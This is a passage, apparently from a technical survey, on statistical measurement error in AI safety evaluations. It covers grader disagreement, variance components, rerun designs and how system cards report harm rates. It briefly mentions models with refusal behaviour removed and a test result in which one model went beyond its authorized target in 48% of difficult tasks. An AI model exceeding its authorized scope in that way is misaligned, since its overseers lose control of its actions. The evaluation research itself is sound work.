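All of these corrections treat the human labels as true. If people catch every harmful response but wrongly mark 1% of harmless ones as harmful, they will report a 2% harm rate as about 3%, and a correction based on their labels will reproduce that error.

Researchers often measure human agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when two people always agree. Bin Safi had pairs of people label small overlapping samples from two models, using six categories. They agreed on 85.0% of the responses from one model (kappa 0.80) and 78.9% from the other (kappa 0.70). FAR.AI's annotators also had a kappa of 0.80. Borderline answers were much harder to label in Bin Safi's study. When the reference grader had called a response evasive, people chose the same category less than half the time.

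People can make the same mistakes as graders. Gao asked two annotators to label 80 responses that contained harmful material surrounded by innocuous text. They disagreed on five, and in two of those a refusal at the start of the response had misled one annotator. The labeling procedure can also add errors. The study of recommendations acknowledges that its labeling form displayed the grader's verdict, which pulls people toward agreeing with it. FAR.AI had people relabel disputed responses without seeing the earlier labels, then adjudicated the remaining disagreements.

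Schwinn and colleagues labeled 2,370 responses themselves and hired contractors for the other 4,272. The contractors had to pass a ten-question quiz, and a check of 90 of their labels found 95% agreement on whether a response was harmful. That is good enough to establish that most of StrongREJECT's flags were wrong, but not to measure a false positive rate as low as 3%.

Some disagreements come from the definition of harm. The coin-flip study used a five-point scale and counted everything from partial compliance upward as harmful, even if the instructions would fail in practice. An evaluator measuring how much practical help a model gives would need experts to check the instructions, and would probably report a lower rate.

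Bin Safi measured how much such decisions can affect scores. One decision was whether to label an answer a refusal or evasive when someone asks how to steal card data and the model explains how to protect it. Labeling such answers evasive raised the share of non-refusals by 8.9 percentage points. Together with two other labeling decisions, it raised the share from 42.3% to 58.7%. The share of compliant answers moved by only 0.2 points, so in this case the decisions affected the refusal rate much more than the harm rate.

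Adjudicators also need a policy to apply. Alloula and colleagues point out that a request about alcohol is unsafe by the standards of many Arabic-speaking countries and acceptable elsewhere. Two teams could therefore label the same response differently without either making a mistake, and no correction formula can reconcile their harm rates until they agree on the policy.

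## Studies that measured several sources together

Most of the experiments so far changed one part of the measuring process and kept the rest fixed. An evaluator choosing between more prompts, more responses and more graders needs to know how the sources of variation compare within one experiment. Three studies from 2026 come close to providing this. Their findings appear to conflict, mostly because the studies measured different quantities. The grader was the largest source of variation in two of them, and the tested model was the largest in the third. One also found that repeated verdicts barely matter, although other work shows that a fifth or more of prompts can flip.

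### Three graders and 141 stored responses

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Solomon Messing, April 2026) includes a safety experiment on 141 responses from four models to 36 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark with 12 hazard categories. Three graders (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) each labeled every response safe or unsafe, eight times for each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures. This produced about 51,000 verdicts, 94% of which were "safe".

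The table gives the main variance components, first for a single verdict and then for the average over all responses, graders and wordings. An item is one prompt with one stored response.

| Component | Share for one verdict | Share for the average |
|---|---|---|
| Differences among items | 22% | 20.8% |
| Item × grader | 44% | 16.7% |
| Repeated verdicts and unexplained remainder | 28% | Under 0.5% |
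| Grader's general strictness | About 1% | 43.8% |
| Wording × grader | About 1% | 12.4% |

The two 1% figures are rough calculations from the right-hand column, because the paper's breakdown of single verdicts doesn't list those components separately.

The columns differ because averaging divides the item component by 141 and the repeat component by about 17,000, the number of verdicts at one temperature, but divides the strictness component by only three, the number of graders. A source that causes about 1% of the variation in single verdicts can therefore cause nearly half of the uncertainty in the average. That 1% corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 2 percentage points in the graders' overall safe rates.

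The mix of sources of variation would be different for an evaluator with one grader and one wording. Undoing the averaging gives about 44% for the combination of wording and grader and 31% for the grader's general strictness. Messing's simulation of how developers could exploit a benchmark, calibrated to the same data, gives similar figures of 46% and 32%.

The paper projects that replacing that single combination with three graders, each using three wordings, would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. The same variance components imply that three graders with one wording would cut it by a little over a third, at three times the cost. Labeling nine times as many items with the original grader would cut it by about a tenth, and repeating every verdict nine times would cut it by about 3%. For these data, adding a second and third grader clearly reduces the error most for the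 money.

According to the paper's abstract, the ordinary standard error is 53% to 70% too small in the safety and ideology experiments. An appendix gives a shortfall of 43% for safety, using a formula that doesn't count a grader's general strictness as error. In the appendix's check of all 45 combinations of grader, wording and temperature, the ordinary 95% interval from a single combination contained the overall average only 80% of the time.

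### The tested models answered only once

In the paper's study of graders, an item is a prompt with its stored response, and a repeat is another call with identical input, so the same grader grades the same text in all eight repeats. The experiment has no separate component for the randomness of the tested models, which is instead included in the differences among items. The figure of under 0.5% means that regrading hardly changes an average over so many verdicts, but it doesn't show how much the average would change if the models answered again.

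Messing analyzes the tested model and the grader separately, and notes that the method leaves out interactions between them. In another experiment, the repeated calls went to the tested models, which answered 200 questions from the knowledge test MMLU. Repeats and the unexplained remainder together made up about 20% of the variance of a single answer. Because a program checks MMLU answers against the correct ones, without a grader, this result can't be combined directly with the safety figures.

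The repeat component also includes rounding differences in the serving stack and any three-way interactions, such as one grader reacting to one wording on one response, which make it too large as a measure of grading noise. However, the paper lists a fixed seed among the model settings, which could have made the repeats too similar wherever a provider honored it.

The item component may be underestimated, because the 141 items come from only 36 prompts. If the four responses to a prompt tend to be safe or unsafe together, the effective number of items is closer to 36, and the item component of the average could be up to four times as large. The average also combines results from the four models, so it isn't the safe rate of any one of them.

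### Fresh responses and five graders

In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer each of the 80 questions in MT-Bench ten times. The same five models then graded every response from 1 to 10. This makes it possible to separate the variation between questions, between responses to the same question, and between graders.

For GPT-5.2, differences between questions accounted for 39% of the variance of a single score, differences in strictness between graders for 21%, and differences between responses to the same question for 5%. The remaining 35% came from interactions and inconsistent grading, which can't be separated because each grader scored each response only once. When scores were averaged over the 80 questions, with one response per question and one grader, strictness accounted for 96% of the variance. Across the five tested models, strictness accounted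 for 18% to 29% of the variance of a single score and over 94% of the variance of the average.

The response component was at most 9% of the variance of a single score, and for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was too small to distinguish from zero. Applying this result to harm rates would be risky, because two differently worded answers to a general question may deserve the same score, while a refusal and a compliant answer get opposite labels.

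The second test, MindEval, is closer to a safety evaluation. It simulates 50 therapy sessions and combines ratings for empathy, safety and clinical appropriateness into a score from 1 to 5. Differences in the graders' strictness caused 32% to 73% of the variance of a single score, a larger share than on MT-Bench, partly because the sessions differed little in difficulty.

A grader's strictness also changed from one test to the other. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient grader on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval, so an evaluator can't measure a grader's strictness once and use it to correct scores on other tests. Strictness depended on the tested model too. Qwen 2.5 7B ranked last by the average of all five graders but tied for first when it graded itself.

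The 94% figure depends partly on how Zhu and colleagues define the correct score. They define it as the average of their five graders, so the grader component is zero by definition when all five are used. If they treated graders as a random factor, the grader component would still make up about 94% of the variance of Claude Sonnet 4.6's average with all five included. Messing's 43.8% also includes uncertainty about graders outside the panel.

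The study proposes rotating the graders, so that each scores an equal share of the responses and their average differences cancel. With five responses per question, rotation reduced the variance of MT-Bench averages by 27% to 40% compared with choosing a grader at random for each response. It also made rankings steadier. The top-ranked model differed from the full panel's in 51% of resampled tests with a single grader, compared with 20% under rotation. The top three models were only 0.14 points apart, so some of these differences were between nearly tied models. Rotation costs no more than using one grader, but it can't remove a bias that the whole panel shares.

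### A test in which the model matters most

*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) compared models on eight Norwegian safety and legal scenarios. A second model, the auditor, questioned the tested model over several turns, and a grader then rated the conversation. The tested models were Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters, each in its normal form and in an "abliterated" version with its refusal behavior removed. The auditors and graders were Qwen3.5 models of up to 122 billion parameters, always at least as large as the tested model. The study ran every combination ten times and had graders of different sizes rate the same conversations.

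The study measures each factor's effect with partial eta-squared, which was 0.52 for the tested model, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the grader. Partial eta-squared divides the variation due to one factor by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. Because this leaves out the other factors, the figures aren't shares of the total, and they add up to more than 1. Converted to approximate shares of the total, they are 38% for the tested model, 14% for the auditor and 12% for the grader, with 36% unexplained.

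This doesn't conflict with the other two studies. A safety test is supposed to detect differences between models, whereas the analyses described above looked for the error in one average score. A test can distinguish a normal model from one that has lost its refusals and still give an imprecise score for either. The contrast between normal and abliterated models was also deliberately large. A developer comparing two ordinary releases would see a smaller difference, but the same graders and auditors would still add their variation.

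The auditor is a source of variation that single-prompt tests don't have. Gautam and colleagues argue that it matters more than the grader when comparing models, because a grader's strictness mostly cancels out, while a different auditor asks different questions and can change the gap between the models. With GPT-5 as the auditor, all the normal models scored so low that the differences among them nearly disappeared. Stronger questioning may reveal more failures, but it can make a test worse at ranking models.

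### Why the shares don't carry over

When Gautam and colleagues dropped the abliterated models from their analysis, the grader's partial eta-squared rose from 0.25 to 0.69, but its approximate share of the total variance rose only from 12% to 18%. Partial eta-squared rose so much mainly because the unexplained remainder fell from 36% to 8% of the total. One likely reason for that fall is that abliterated models already scored near the bottom, so a stronger auditor could lower only the normal models' scores. A statistical model with one fixed effect per auditor can't represent this difference, so the mismatch is counted as unexplained.

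Adding GPT-5 as an auditor and grader also changed the figures, raising partial eta-squared to 0.39 for the auditor and lowering it to 0.18 for the grader. The original graders included some that few evaluators would choose. The smallest grader passed or downgraded to minor 44% of the failures that GPT-5 rated as severe. A study that used only capable graders would probably find a smaller grader component.

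Messing's results show that better graders don't always agree more. In an additional experiment, three panels of three graders each judged the same 24 AILuminate items. The last column below is calculated from the paper's components for an average based on one verdict per item from one grader.

| Panel | Item × grader, one verdict | General strictness, one verdict | General strictness, average |
|---|---|---|---|
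| Original three graders | 23.8% | 0.1% | About 2% |
| GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.6% | 4.0% | About 50% |
| Three open-weight models | 28.3% | 0.3% | About 7% |

The strongest panel disagreed most about which items were safe. Messing concludes that the disagreement is real and doesn't come from mixing strong and weak graders. The exact figures are unreliable because the study used only 24 items and three graders per panel. Even equally strict graders would have somewhat different averages because of scattered disagreements over single items. Allowing for this reduces the 50% to a little over a third, which is still far above the other panels.

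The results also depend on whether the analysis uses probabilities or log-odds. On the original 141 items, switching from probabilities to log-odds raises the item-by-grader interaction from 44% to 87% and lowers the repeat component from 28% to 2%, even though the verdicts are the same. At a safe rate of 94%, small differences in probability correspond to large differences in log-odds.

The format of the verdict can also change how much the graders' general leanings affect the scores. In the paper's experiment on political ideology, these leanings caused 1.7% of the variance when graders scored answers from 1 to 5, but 20.7% when they chose between two answers. One grader chose the first answer in 5% to 15% of cases and another in 55% to 71%. Averaging such results gives a number that matches none of the graders' results, so it would be better to find out why they disagree.

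A study can't measure the effect of anything it holds constant. Gautam and colleagues used one set of scenarios throughout, so their percentage shares of the variance leave out the effect of scenario choice. Such shares are useful for understanding one study but don't apply to other studies. An evaluator planning a new test should therefore reuse the variance components themselves, in squared percentage points, and only where the graders, prompts and settings are similar.

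### Many flips but a steady average

The within-prompt variance determines both how many labels change between runs and how far the score moves. If it averages v over the prompts and the responses are independent, then for n prompts:

expected flip rate between two runs = 2v

standard deviation of the change in score = √(2v/n) = √(flip rate/n)

If one in five of the 876 prompts in Larsen's study had an 18% chance of producing a harmful response and the others never produced one, about 20% of the prompts would flip at least once over 20 responses per prompt. That is within the range observed in the study. The average within-prompt variance would be only about 0.03, because most prompts would never change and the others would usually get the same label.

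About 52 labels change between two runs. Most changes cancel, so the net change is typically about seven labels, or 0.8 percentage points. This source gives a single run a standard error of 0.6 points. An evaluator could therefore truthfully report both that a fifth of the prompts are unstable and that reruns typically move the harm rate by less than a point.

The average varies more between runs when there are fewer prompts. At the same flip rate of 6%, the change between two runs has a standard deviation of 2.4 points for 100 prompts and 7.7 points for a category with 10.

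Messing's repeat component is tiny partly because the average includes thousands of verdicts. If each of the 141 items had only one verdict, that component could have moved the average by up to about 1 percentage point. This is close to the paper's standard error of 1.4 points for the full design, calculated without the graders' general strictness.

A similar distinction applies to the reruns by Gautam and colleagues. For normal models, one run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points on a 0–100 scale, and the average of nine runs by only 0.9. According to an appendix, these are distances for single scenarios. The nine runs were also among the ten they were compared with, so the 0.9 figure makes them look more precise than they are. If the runs are independent, a nine-run average for one scenario typically lies about 3 points from its long-run value. Averaging over the eight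 scenarios reduces this to about 1 point, so ten runs give a fairly steady overall score.

These calculations assume independent errors, but a shared seed or a slow server would make errors correlated. In the study's comparison of two model families, Borealis and Gemma, two Borealis models had rerun standard deviations of 4.4 and 5.0 points over 36 scenarios. If the errors were independent, the standard deviation on a typical scenario would have to be 26 to 30 points. That is possible for models that score near the middle of the scale, but errors shared across a run could also explain the variation.

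Items with unstable verdicts deserve attention even when the average is steady. In another of Messing's experiments, nine people labeled 50 responses about state institutions. Model graders agreed with the human majority on every response in the third with the steadiest verdicts, on 78.6% in the middle third and on 54.6% in the least steady third. The sample is small, but the result suggests that people should read the unstable items first.

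Unstable verdicts were also more common in some harm categories than in others. In the AILuminate data, the repeat component was 0.001 for specialized advice and 0.033 for sex crimes. If inconsistent grading accounted for all of it, two verdicts on the same response would differ about 0.2% of the time for specialized advice and 6.6% for sex crimes, so an overall repeat rate would be a poor guide to either category.

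### The combination that is still missing

None of the three studies separates the effects of the model's randomness, the grader's inconsistency and the serving stack on scores for safety prompts. The studies only partly cover decoding settings, since Messing varied the grader's temperature but not the tested models' temperature.

| Source | Messing | Zhu and colleagues | Gautam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
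| Prompts | 36, merged with the stored responses | 80 and 50 | Eight scenarios, held fixed |
| New responses | None | Ten and five per prompt | Ten runs, merged with interactions |
| Graders | Three | Five | Four sizes of one model, then GPT-5 |
| Repeated verdicts | Eight | None | Only for GPT-5 |
| Serving stack | No separate component | No separate component | No separate component |

Messing also surveyed 13 well-known benchmarks and annotation studies. None accounted for variation in both the tested model's settings and the choice of grader. Messing's method covers both, but the paper's experiments apply it to one at a time.

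Adding up components from separate studies can't replace measuring them together, because the sources affect each other. A model that often hedges gives the grader more borderline responses than one that always refuses clearly, so the amount of grading noise depends on the model and its temperature. An experiment can't measure this if it regrades only one stored response per prompt, or if it collects many responses but grades each only once. In the MT-Bench data from Zhu and colleagues, the residual, which combines these interactions with inconsistent grading, accounts for 35% to 50% of the variance of a single score.

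## How to rerun an evaluation so that the sources separate

Variance components from other studies are a poor guide to a new test, but an evaluator can measure most of them directly by rerunning the test in stages. Each stage lets one more source vary and keeps the remaining sources fixed, so any additional disagreement between scores comes from that source.

### The order of the reruns

The evaluator starts with an ordinary run and saves the exact text sent to and received from the model, the seed of each request and the label. The first rerun sends the saved responses to the same grader, so only the grader's inconsistency can change a label. The second generates new responses with the old seeds on the ordinary serving stack, which adds the effect of rounding. The third uses new seeds, which adds the sampler's random draws. After that, the evaluator changes the grader, the provider or the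 day, one at a time.

The second rerun works even at temperature 1 because reusing the old seed reproduces the original random numbers. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) explains that a seeded request draws one random number for each token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to random number. Rounding therefore changes the choice only when the highest ratios are nearly equal.

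Suppose the evaluation has 500 prompts with one response each, and the evaluator compares the harmful-or-not labels from each rerun with the original ones.

| Rerun | Free to vary | Labels that differ | Half of that | Newly added component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrade saved responses | Grader | 2% | 0.010 | Grader: 0.010 |
| Regenerate, same seeds | Grader, serving | 3% | 0.015 | Serving: 0.005 |
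| Regenerate, new seeds | Grader, serving, sampling | 10% | 0.050 | Sampling: 0.035 |

### From disagreements to variances

Half the share of changed labels estimates the average variance within a prompt. If a prompt has harm probability p, two independent labels differ with probability 2p(1 − p), the same formula used earlier for repeated verdicts. The variance of a single label is p(1 − p), which is half of that. This ratio is the same for every prompt, so it also holds for the average.

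Each rerun also varies the sources freed in earlier reruns, because new responses need new verdicts. By the law of total variance, the contributions add up, so subtracting each row from the next gives the variance from the newly freed source. The three components sum to 0.050. With 500 prompts, the standard error is √(0.050/500), or 1 percentage point. This error applies only to reruns on the same prompts. If the harm rate is 10%, differences between prompts add another 0.040, which raises the standard error to 1.3 points.

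The halving rule works only with yes-or-no labels, so an evaluator with three categories should merge them into two first. With three categories, Larsen found that the grader disagreed with itself on 0.44% of pairs of identical Llama responses and 3.61% of pairs from Qwen 2.5. Merging categories can only remove disagreements, so the grader component for a harm rate would be at most 0.002 for the Llama pairs and 0.018 for the Qwen pairs. Responses that repeat word for word are probably often stock refusals, which are easy to grade, so it is safer to regrade every response. The grader should also run at its usual temperature. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier tests in which graders repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1.

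A grader that always gives the same response the same label can still cause label changes in the second rerun, by labeling a reworded refusal differently. The subtraction would then attribute the change to serving, although the model refused both times. Most of the candidate flips that Kadadekar's reviewer read were errors of this kind. In the example, the second rerun changes only 15 labels, so a person can read every pair of responses.

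### Changing the grader, provider or day

These changes can shift the whole score in one direction, so the evaluator also needs to count the labels that changed in each direction. Larsen's two graders both labeled 35,005 responses. If only COMPLY counts as harmful, Claude 3.5 Haiku flagged 1,498 responses that Llama 3.1 70B did not, and the reverse happened for 538. The graders disagreed on 5.8% of responses, and their harm rates differed by 2.7 points. Treating the disagreement as random would suggest a standard error of 0.8 points on 500 prompts, much smaller than the 2.7-point gap.

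A sign test can help distinguish a real shift from chance. It divides the net change by the square root of the number of changed labels, and a result above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. Wang shows that this gives nearly the same answer as the usual paired standard error. If 50 of 500 labels change after a switch of provider, the net change has to be at least 14 labels, or 2.8 points, to reach that threshold. A smaller shift could easily be sampling variation, and detecting one requires more prompts or several responses per prompt.

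### What has to hold

The guide to measurement uncertainty from JCGM (2008), a joint committee of metrology organizations, tells laboratories to ask how independent their repeated observations are. If a procedure includes zeroing an instrument, for example, the laboratory should zero it before every repetition. For an agent evaluation, this would mean starting each run in a fresh container.

Reruns that return cached responses are not independent at all. Anand found the stored copies described earlier only because the software had logged an identifier for every response. The logs should also record the model version, the time and a fingerprint of the prompt. Anand also found that some reasoning models used as graders returned empty answers because the token limit left room only for a score. An evaluator who unknowingly drops these cases will measure the grader's consistency only on the remaining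 responses.

The service also has to use the seeds it receives. A quick check is to take a prompt that gets varied answers and send it several times with the same seed, then several times with different seeds. Responses with the same seed should usually match for a long stretch, while those with different seeds should diverge early.

Each prompt needs its own seed, which the second rerun then reuses. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* tested Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice questions with one seed shared by every question in a run. The proportions of A, B, C and D answers varied between runs 11.8 times as much as they would have if the questions had been independent. With independent draws, the ratio was 1.03. A shared seed doesn't change the expected disagreement on each prompt, so the table above would look normal even while the overall score moved by far more than 1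 point.

### When the service offers no seed or temperature

Many commercial services don't let the evaluator choose either setting. The evaluator can still regrade saved responses and generate new ones, but can't repeat the old random draws. In the example, these two reruns would give the 2% and the 10%, so serving and sampling together would account for 0.040. Sending more requests can't separate the two, because each request may use both new random numbers and a different batch.

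The error bar is unaffected because it needs only the sum, but the evaluator can't learn whether batch-invariant serving would make the results noticeably steadier. Testing an open model on a local machine would answer this only for that model and machine. If the service allows temperature 0, repeated greedy runs give a rough indication of serving noise, but rounding may affect the results more or less at the temperature users get.

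Changes over time are easier to detect from outside. The evaluator can send each prompt twice within a few minutes and again a week later. If labels differ much more often between the two weeks than between the first two runs, something has probably changed. Regrading the first week's responses in the second week helps show whether the grader changed.

### How many reruns are enough

Running the whole evaluation five times and reporting the standard deviation of the scores is a common shortcut, but it gives a very uncertain estimate. For n independent, normally distributed scores, the relative error of the standard deviation is about 1/√(2(n − 1)), which is 35% for five runs and 24% for ten. JCGM's more exact calculation gives 76% for two runs, 36% for five and 10% for fifty. If five scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is about 0.6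 to 2.9 points.

Labels for individual prompts contain much more information than overall scores. Two runs give one difference between overall scores but 500 comparisons between labels. If 50 labels are expected to change, the relative error of the disagreement rate is at most about 13%. The standard error calculated from that rate is then off by about 7%, compared with 76% for the standard deviation of the two scores.

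This advantage is smaller when the harm rate is low. In Wang's simulation, every question had a 50% chance of success, and prompt-level data reduced the variance of the estimate about 500-fold. With a 5% chance, the same calculation gives a reduction of about 15-fold, because labels change less often.

The spread of overall scores is still a useful check, because the prompt-level estimate misses errors that affect a whole run. If the runs are independent, the variance of the overall scores should be close to the within-prompt variance divided by the number of prompts. With ten independent runs, the ratio of the observed variance to this expected value falls between about 0.3 and 2.1 in 95% of cases. A much higher ratio suggests a shared seed, a slow server or a change in the model partway through.

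Small components are the hardest to measure because they are differences between two uncertain numbers. In the example, the serving component is calculated from the difference between 15 changed labels and 10. If the two counts are independent, their difference has a standard error of about 5, so the estimate is 0.005 ± 0.005. If the experiment were repeated, the second rerun would change fewer labels than the first about one time in eight, which would make the estimated variance negative.

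A negative estimate usually means that the component is too small to measure with the available data. Some software hides this by reporting negative estimates as zero. Minitab does so, according to its *Methods and formulas for gage R&R table in Crossed Gage R&R Study*, which covers studies of factory measurements. An evaluator who averages such results over many harm categories will overestimate the component, because the program has removed the negative errors and kept the positive ones.

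Comparing the responses can make the serving estimate more precise. If the same seed produces an identical response, serving can't have changed the label, so the evaluator can leave that prompt out of the subtraction. If only a fifth of the responses changed, the standard error in the example would fall from 0.005 to about 0.003. The gain is small when most responses change, as they did for Qwen 2.5 in Larsen's greedy runs.

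With more than two runs per stage, analysis of variance replaces the halved disagreement rate. Metrologists call this layered design a nested experiment, and BSI's *measurement and uncertainty for metrological applications* gives a framework for estimating the variance components.

### Dividing the budget

The three reruns in the example triple the number of responses and quadruple the number of verdicts, but the responses with new seeds also make the estimate of the harm rate more precise. A pilot on part of the prompt set needs fewer responses and verdicts. Solomon Messing reports in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that a small pilot led to the same broad design advice as a full run eight times as large.

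#### Prompts and responses

The earlier advice to prefer new prompts over repeated responses assumes that new prompts are free. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) states this condition in its proof that one response per prompt is best for a fixed number of responses. Safety prompts often do cost extra, because experts have to write and check them. If a new prompt costs c times as much as a response with its verdict, the best number of responses per prompt is:

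√(c × variance within prompts / variance between prompts)

With the example's variances of 0.050 and 0.040, and prompts that cost 20 times as much as responses, this gives five responses per prompt.

The calculation changes when the score only needs to describe a fixed benchmark. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) shows that the error from variation between items then shrinks as the sample covers more of them, and disappears once it includes them all. After that, only repeats can reduce the remaining error. Messing compared two plans on MMLU with the same budget. One asked every question three times. The other, based on a pilot, added questions until they ran out, then added new wordings of the instructions. The first plan had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the second.

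Prompts don't all need the same number of repeats. *Position* (2025) proposes a two-step method that samples every prompt a few times, then gives each one further responses in proportion to its estimated standard deviation. In the earlier example with 1,000 responses to 200 prompts, one in six of them risky, an ideal version of this allocation would cut the rerun standard error from 0.6 to 0.3 points. The standard error for the wider population of prompts would fall only from 1.7 to 1.6 points.

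In safety tests, the method can miss rare harmful responses. A prompt with a 5% chance of a harmful response has a 77% chance of producing none in a five-response pilot. Its estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and it would get no further responses. Evaluators should therefore set a minimum number of further responses for every prompt. They should also average the labels within each prompt before averaging across prompts, or the unstable prompts will count too much.

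#### Graders

Adding a second grader can improve reliability more than adding many prompts. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, Anand calculated that one grader would need 153 items to distinguish systems as reliably as two graders with 30. In Messing's safety data, using fewer items and more graders lowered the standard error by 9% at the same cost. Beyond about 1,000 calls, more spending reduced the error little. The full design, with five wordings and eight repeats, lowered the standard error by only another 5% compared with three graders and three wordings, at 120 times the original cost.

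Other methods choose which responses to grade repeatedly. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) assigns more grading calls to the responses whose scores vary most, to limit the largest error on any single response. This suits an evaluator who investigates individual failures better than one who wants an average harm rate. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the idea to several graders with different costs, and gives more weight to those whose scores vary less. For harm labels, that weighting is safe only if the graders are right on average, because a grader that labels every response harmless has no variance and would get all the weight.

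#### Human labels

An evaluator who ignores the grader and has people label randomly chosen responses needs p(1 − p)/s² labels, where p is the harm rate and s is the desired standard error. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses this formula as its baseline. For a 2% harm rate and a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, the evaluator needs 784 labels.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a grader can reduce the number of human labels needed even if it agrees only moderately with people. If the grader labels far more responses than people do, the number falls by a fraction R², the share of the variance in human labels that the grader's labels predict. The grader with 90% sensitivity and a 3% false positive rate has an R² of about 0.33 at a 2% harm rate, so about 530 human labels would be enough. But if a small pilot overestimated R² at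 0.6, the evaluator would plan for only 314 labels and get a standard error of 0.65 points. Planning with a value near the low end of the pilot's interval for R² is therefore safer.

Correcting the score with the grader's error rates requires examples of both harmful and harmless responses. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a pilot that has equal numbers of each. They add one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary error to each group, so that a pilot without mistakes doesn't produce an error rate of zero, and then divide the remaining labels between the groups according to the estimated error rates. Collecting the harmful examples can take the most work, since at a 2% harm rate people would have to read about 5,000 random responses to find 100. Reading only flagged responses would be faster, but it would make the grader's sensitivity look perfect.

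### When two models share the error

When two models are compared, errors that affect both scores equally cancel out. The evaluator should therefore use the same prompts, grader and serving stack for both models, and alternate requests between them so that a slow hour affects both.

Shared seeds can also cancel part of the sampling noise. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) runs the compared models with the same random numbers for each prompt. This leaves each model's distribution of responses unchanged and requires no extra computation. In the 500-prompt example, the difference between two models' harm rates has a rerun standard error of 1.4 points with independent seeds. If shared seeds gave the two models' sampling noise a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would fall to 1.1 points. The correlation is likely to be higher for two versions of one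 model than for unrelated models, whose texts will soon diverge. The seed should still differ from prompt to prompt.

*Scoring What Matters* (2026) notes that an evaluator using this coupling can reach the same benchmark conclusions with fewer samples, but that rankings based on pairwise comparisons can change. The evaluator can also skip grading when both models give the same response, because that prompt adds nothing to the difference between their scores.

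An evaluator can test the whole comparison procedure by treating two independent runs of one model as two different models. Anand did this with extra runs of twelve systems, so any measured difference had to be an error. At the 5% significance level, about one such comparison in twenty should appear significant. If many more do, the standard error is too small.

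## How safety reports should state their uncertainty

Most readers of a system card see one percentage per test, sometimes with a ± figure. The ± usually covers only random error. It doesn't show how often the grader was wrong, or what the score would have been with another grader or sampling temperature.

### What developers publish now

Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives ± figures for its harmful-request tests. The score for conversations about suicide and self-harm is 60% ± 14 points, which corresponds to about 50 independent conversations if the range is an ordinary 95% interval. Such an interval doesn't account for grading errors, so it would be just as wide if the grader had misjudged one conversation in five.

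In the card's summary, Anthropic writes that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests "somewhat more often" than recent Claude models, and performed about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. "About as well" is a weak finding when a test is small, because two scores with intervals of ±14 points would usually fail to show a real difference of 10 points.

The card is more helpful about settings. Each section states which configuration of the model Anthropic tested, and the results come from the final version unless the card says otherwise. Anthropic also tested the model on claude.ai, where the safety instructions in the system prompt improved its handling of harmful requests. The latest release has an optional fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A card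 should state whether the tests used this mode, even if nothing suggests that it affects refusals.

Changes to the prompt set make system cards harder to compare. *Section 8*, an outside summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's harmless response rate as 97.84%, 1.4 points below that of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had meanwhile added a category for illegal and controlled substances, split one mental health test in two and merged two child safety tests. The gap reflects the models alone only if Anthropic also ran Opus 4.6 on the new prompts. The change in prompts could matter a good deal, since the substances category later caused most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

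The second decimal in 97.84% also suggests more precision than the test can have. At that rate, a standard error of 0.01 points would require about two million independent responses. A count such as "43 harmful responses out of 2,000" would be more informative, because readers can calculate the precision from it.

According to its evaluations page, OpenAI uses an automatic grader to check whether responses are "not_unsafe" on a standard set of prompts and a harder "challenge" set. Its launch material for GPT-6 Astra mostly gives bare percentages. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. An interval would hardly matter here, because even with 50 prompts per model the gap would be about four standard errors.

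A result of zero needs a sample size. OpenAI tested whether models go beyond their authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible, and reports rates of 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's true rate could be as high as 14% if the test had 20 cases, or 1% if it had 300. In its safety overview, OpenAI describes some results in words instead of numbers. It calls Astra "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" and refers readers to the full card. Without a number, "significantly" could mean that the difference is large or only that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

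Public benchmarks also vary in what they report. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* surveys several and reports that AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena give intervals that account for the choice of test items, but that none of the benchmarks separates out the variance due to prompt wording, temperature or interactions. AILuminate's first version combined several graders. Since version 1.2 it has used a deterministic evaluator trained by MLCommons, the organization behind the benchmark. Regrading the same responses with this evaluator should give the same results, so readers need to know its accuracy against human labels rather than its variance across regrades.

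When a scoring choice is debatable, some evaluators publish the results of both options. When Claude Fable 5 refuses certain requests, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers in its place. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis included these fallback answers in its scores. Vals AI, another tester, published one set of scores that included them and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

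The same article describes Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks on which Fable 5 refused about 35% of the time. The switch to Opus 4.8 appeared in a separate log event, not in the response, so an evaluator who saved only the responses would not have known which model wrote them.

### Revisions after publication

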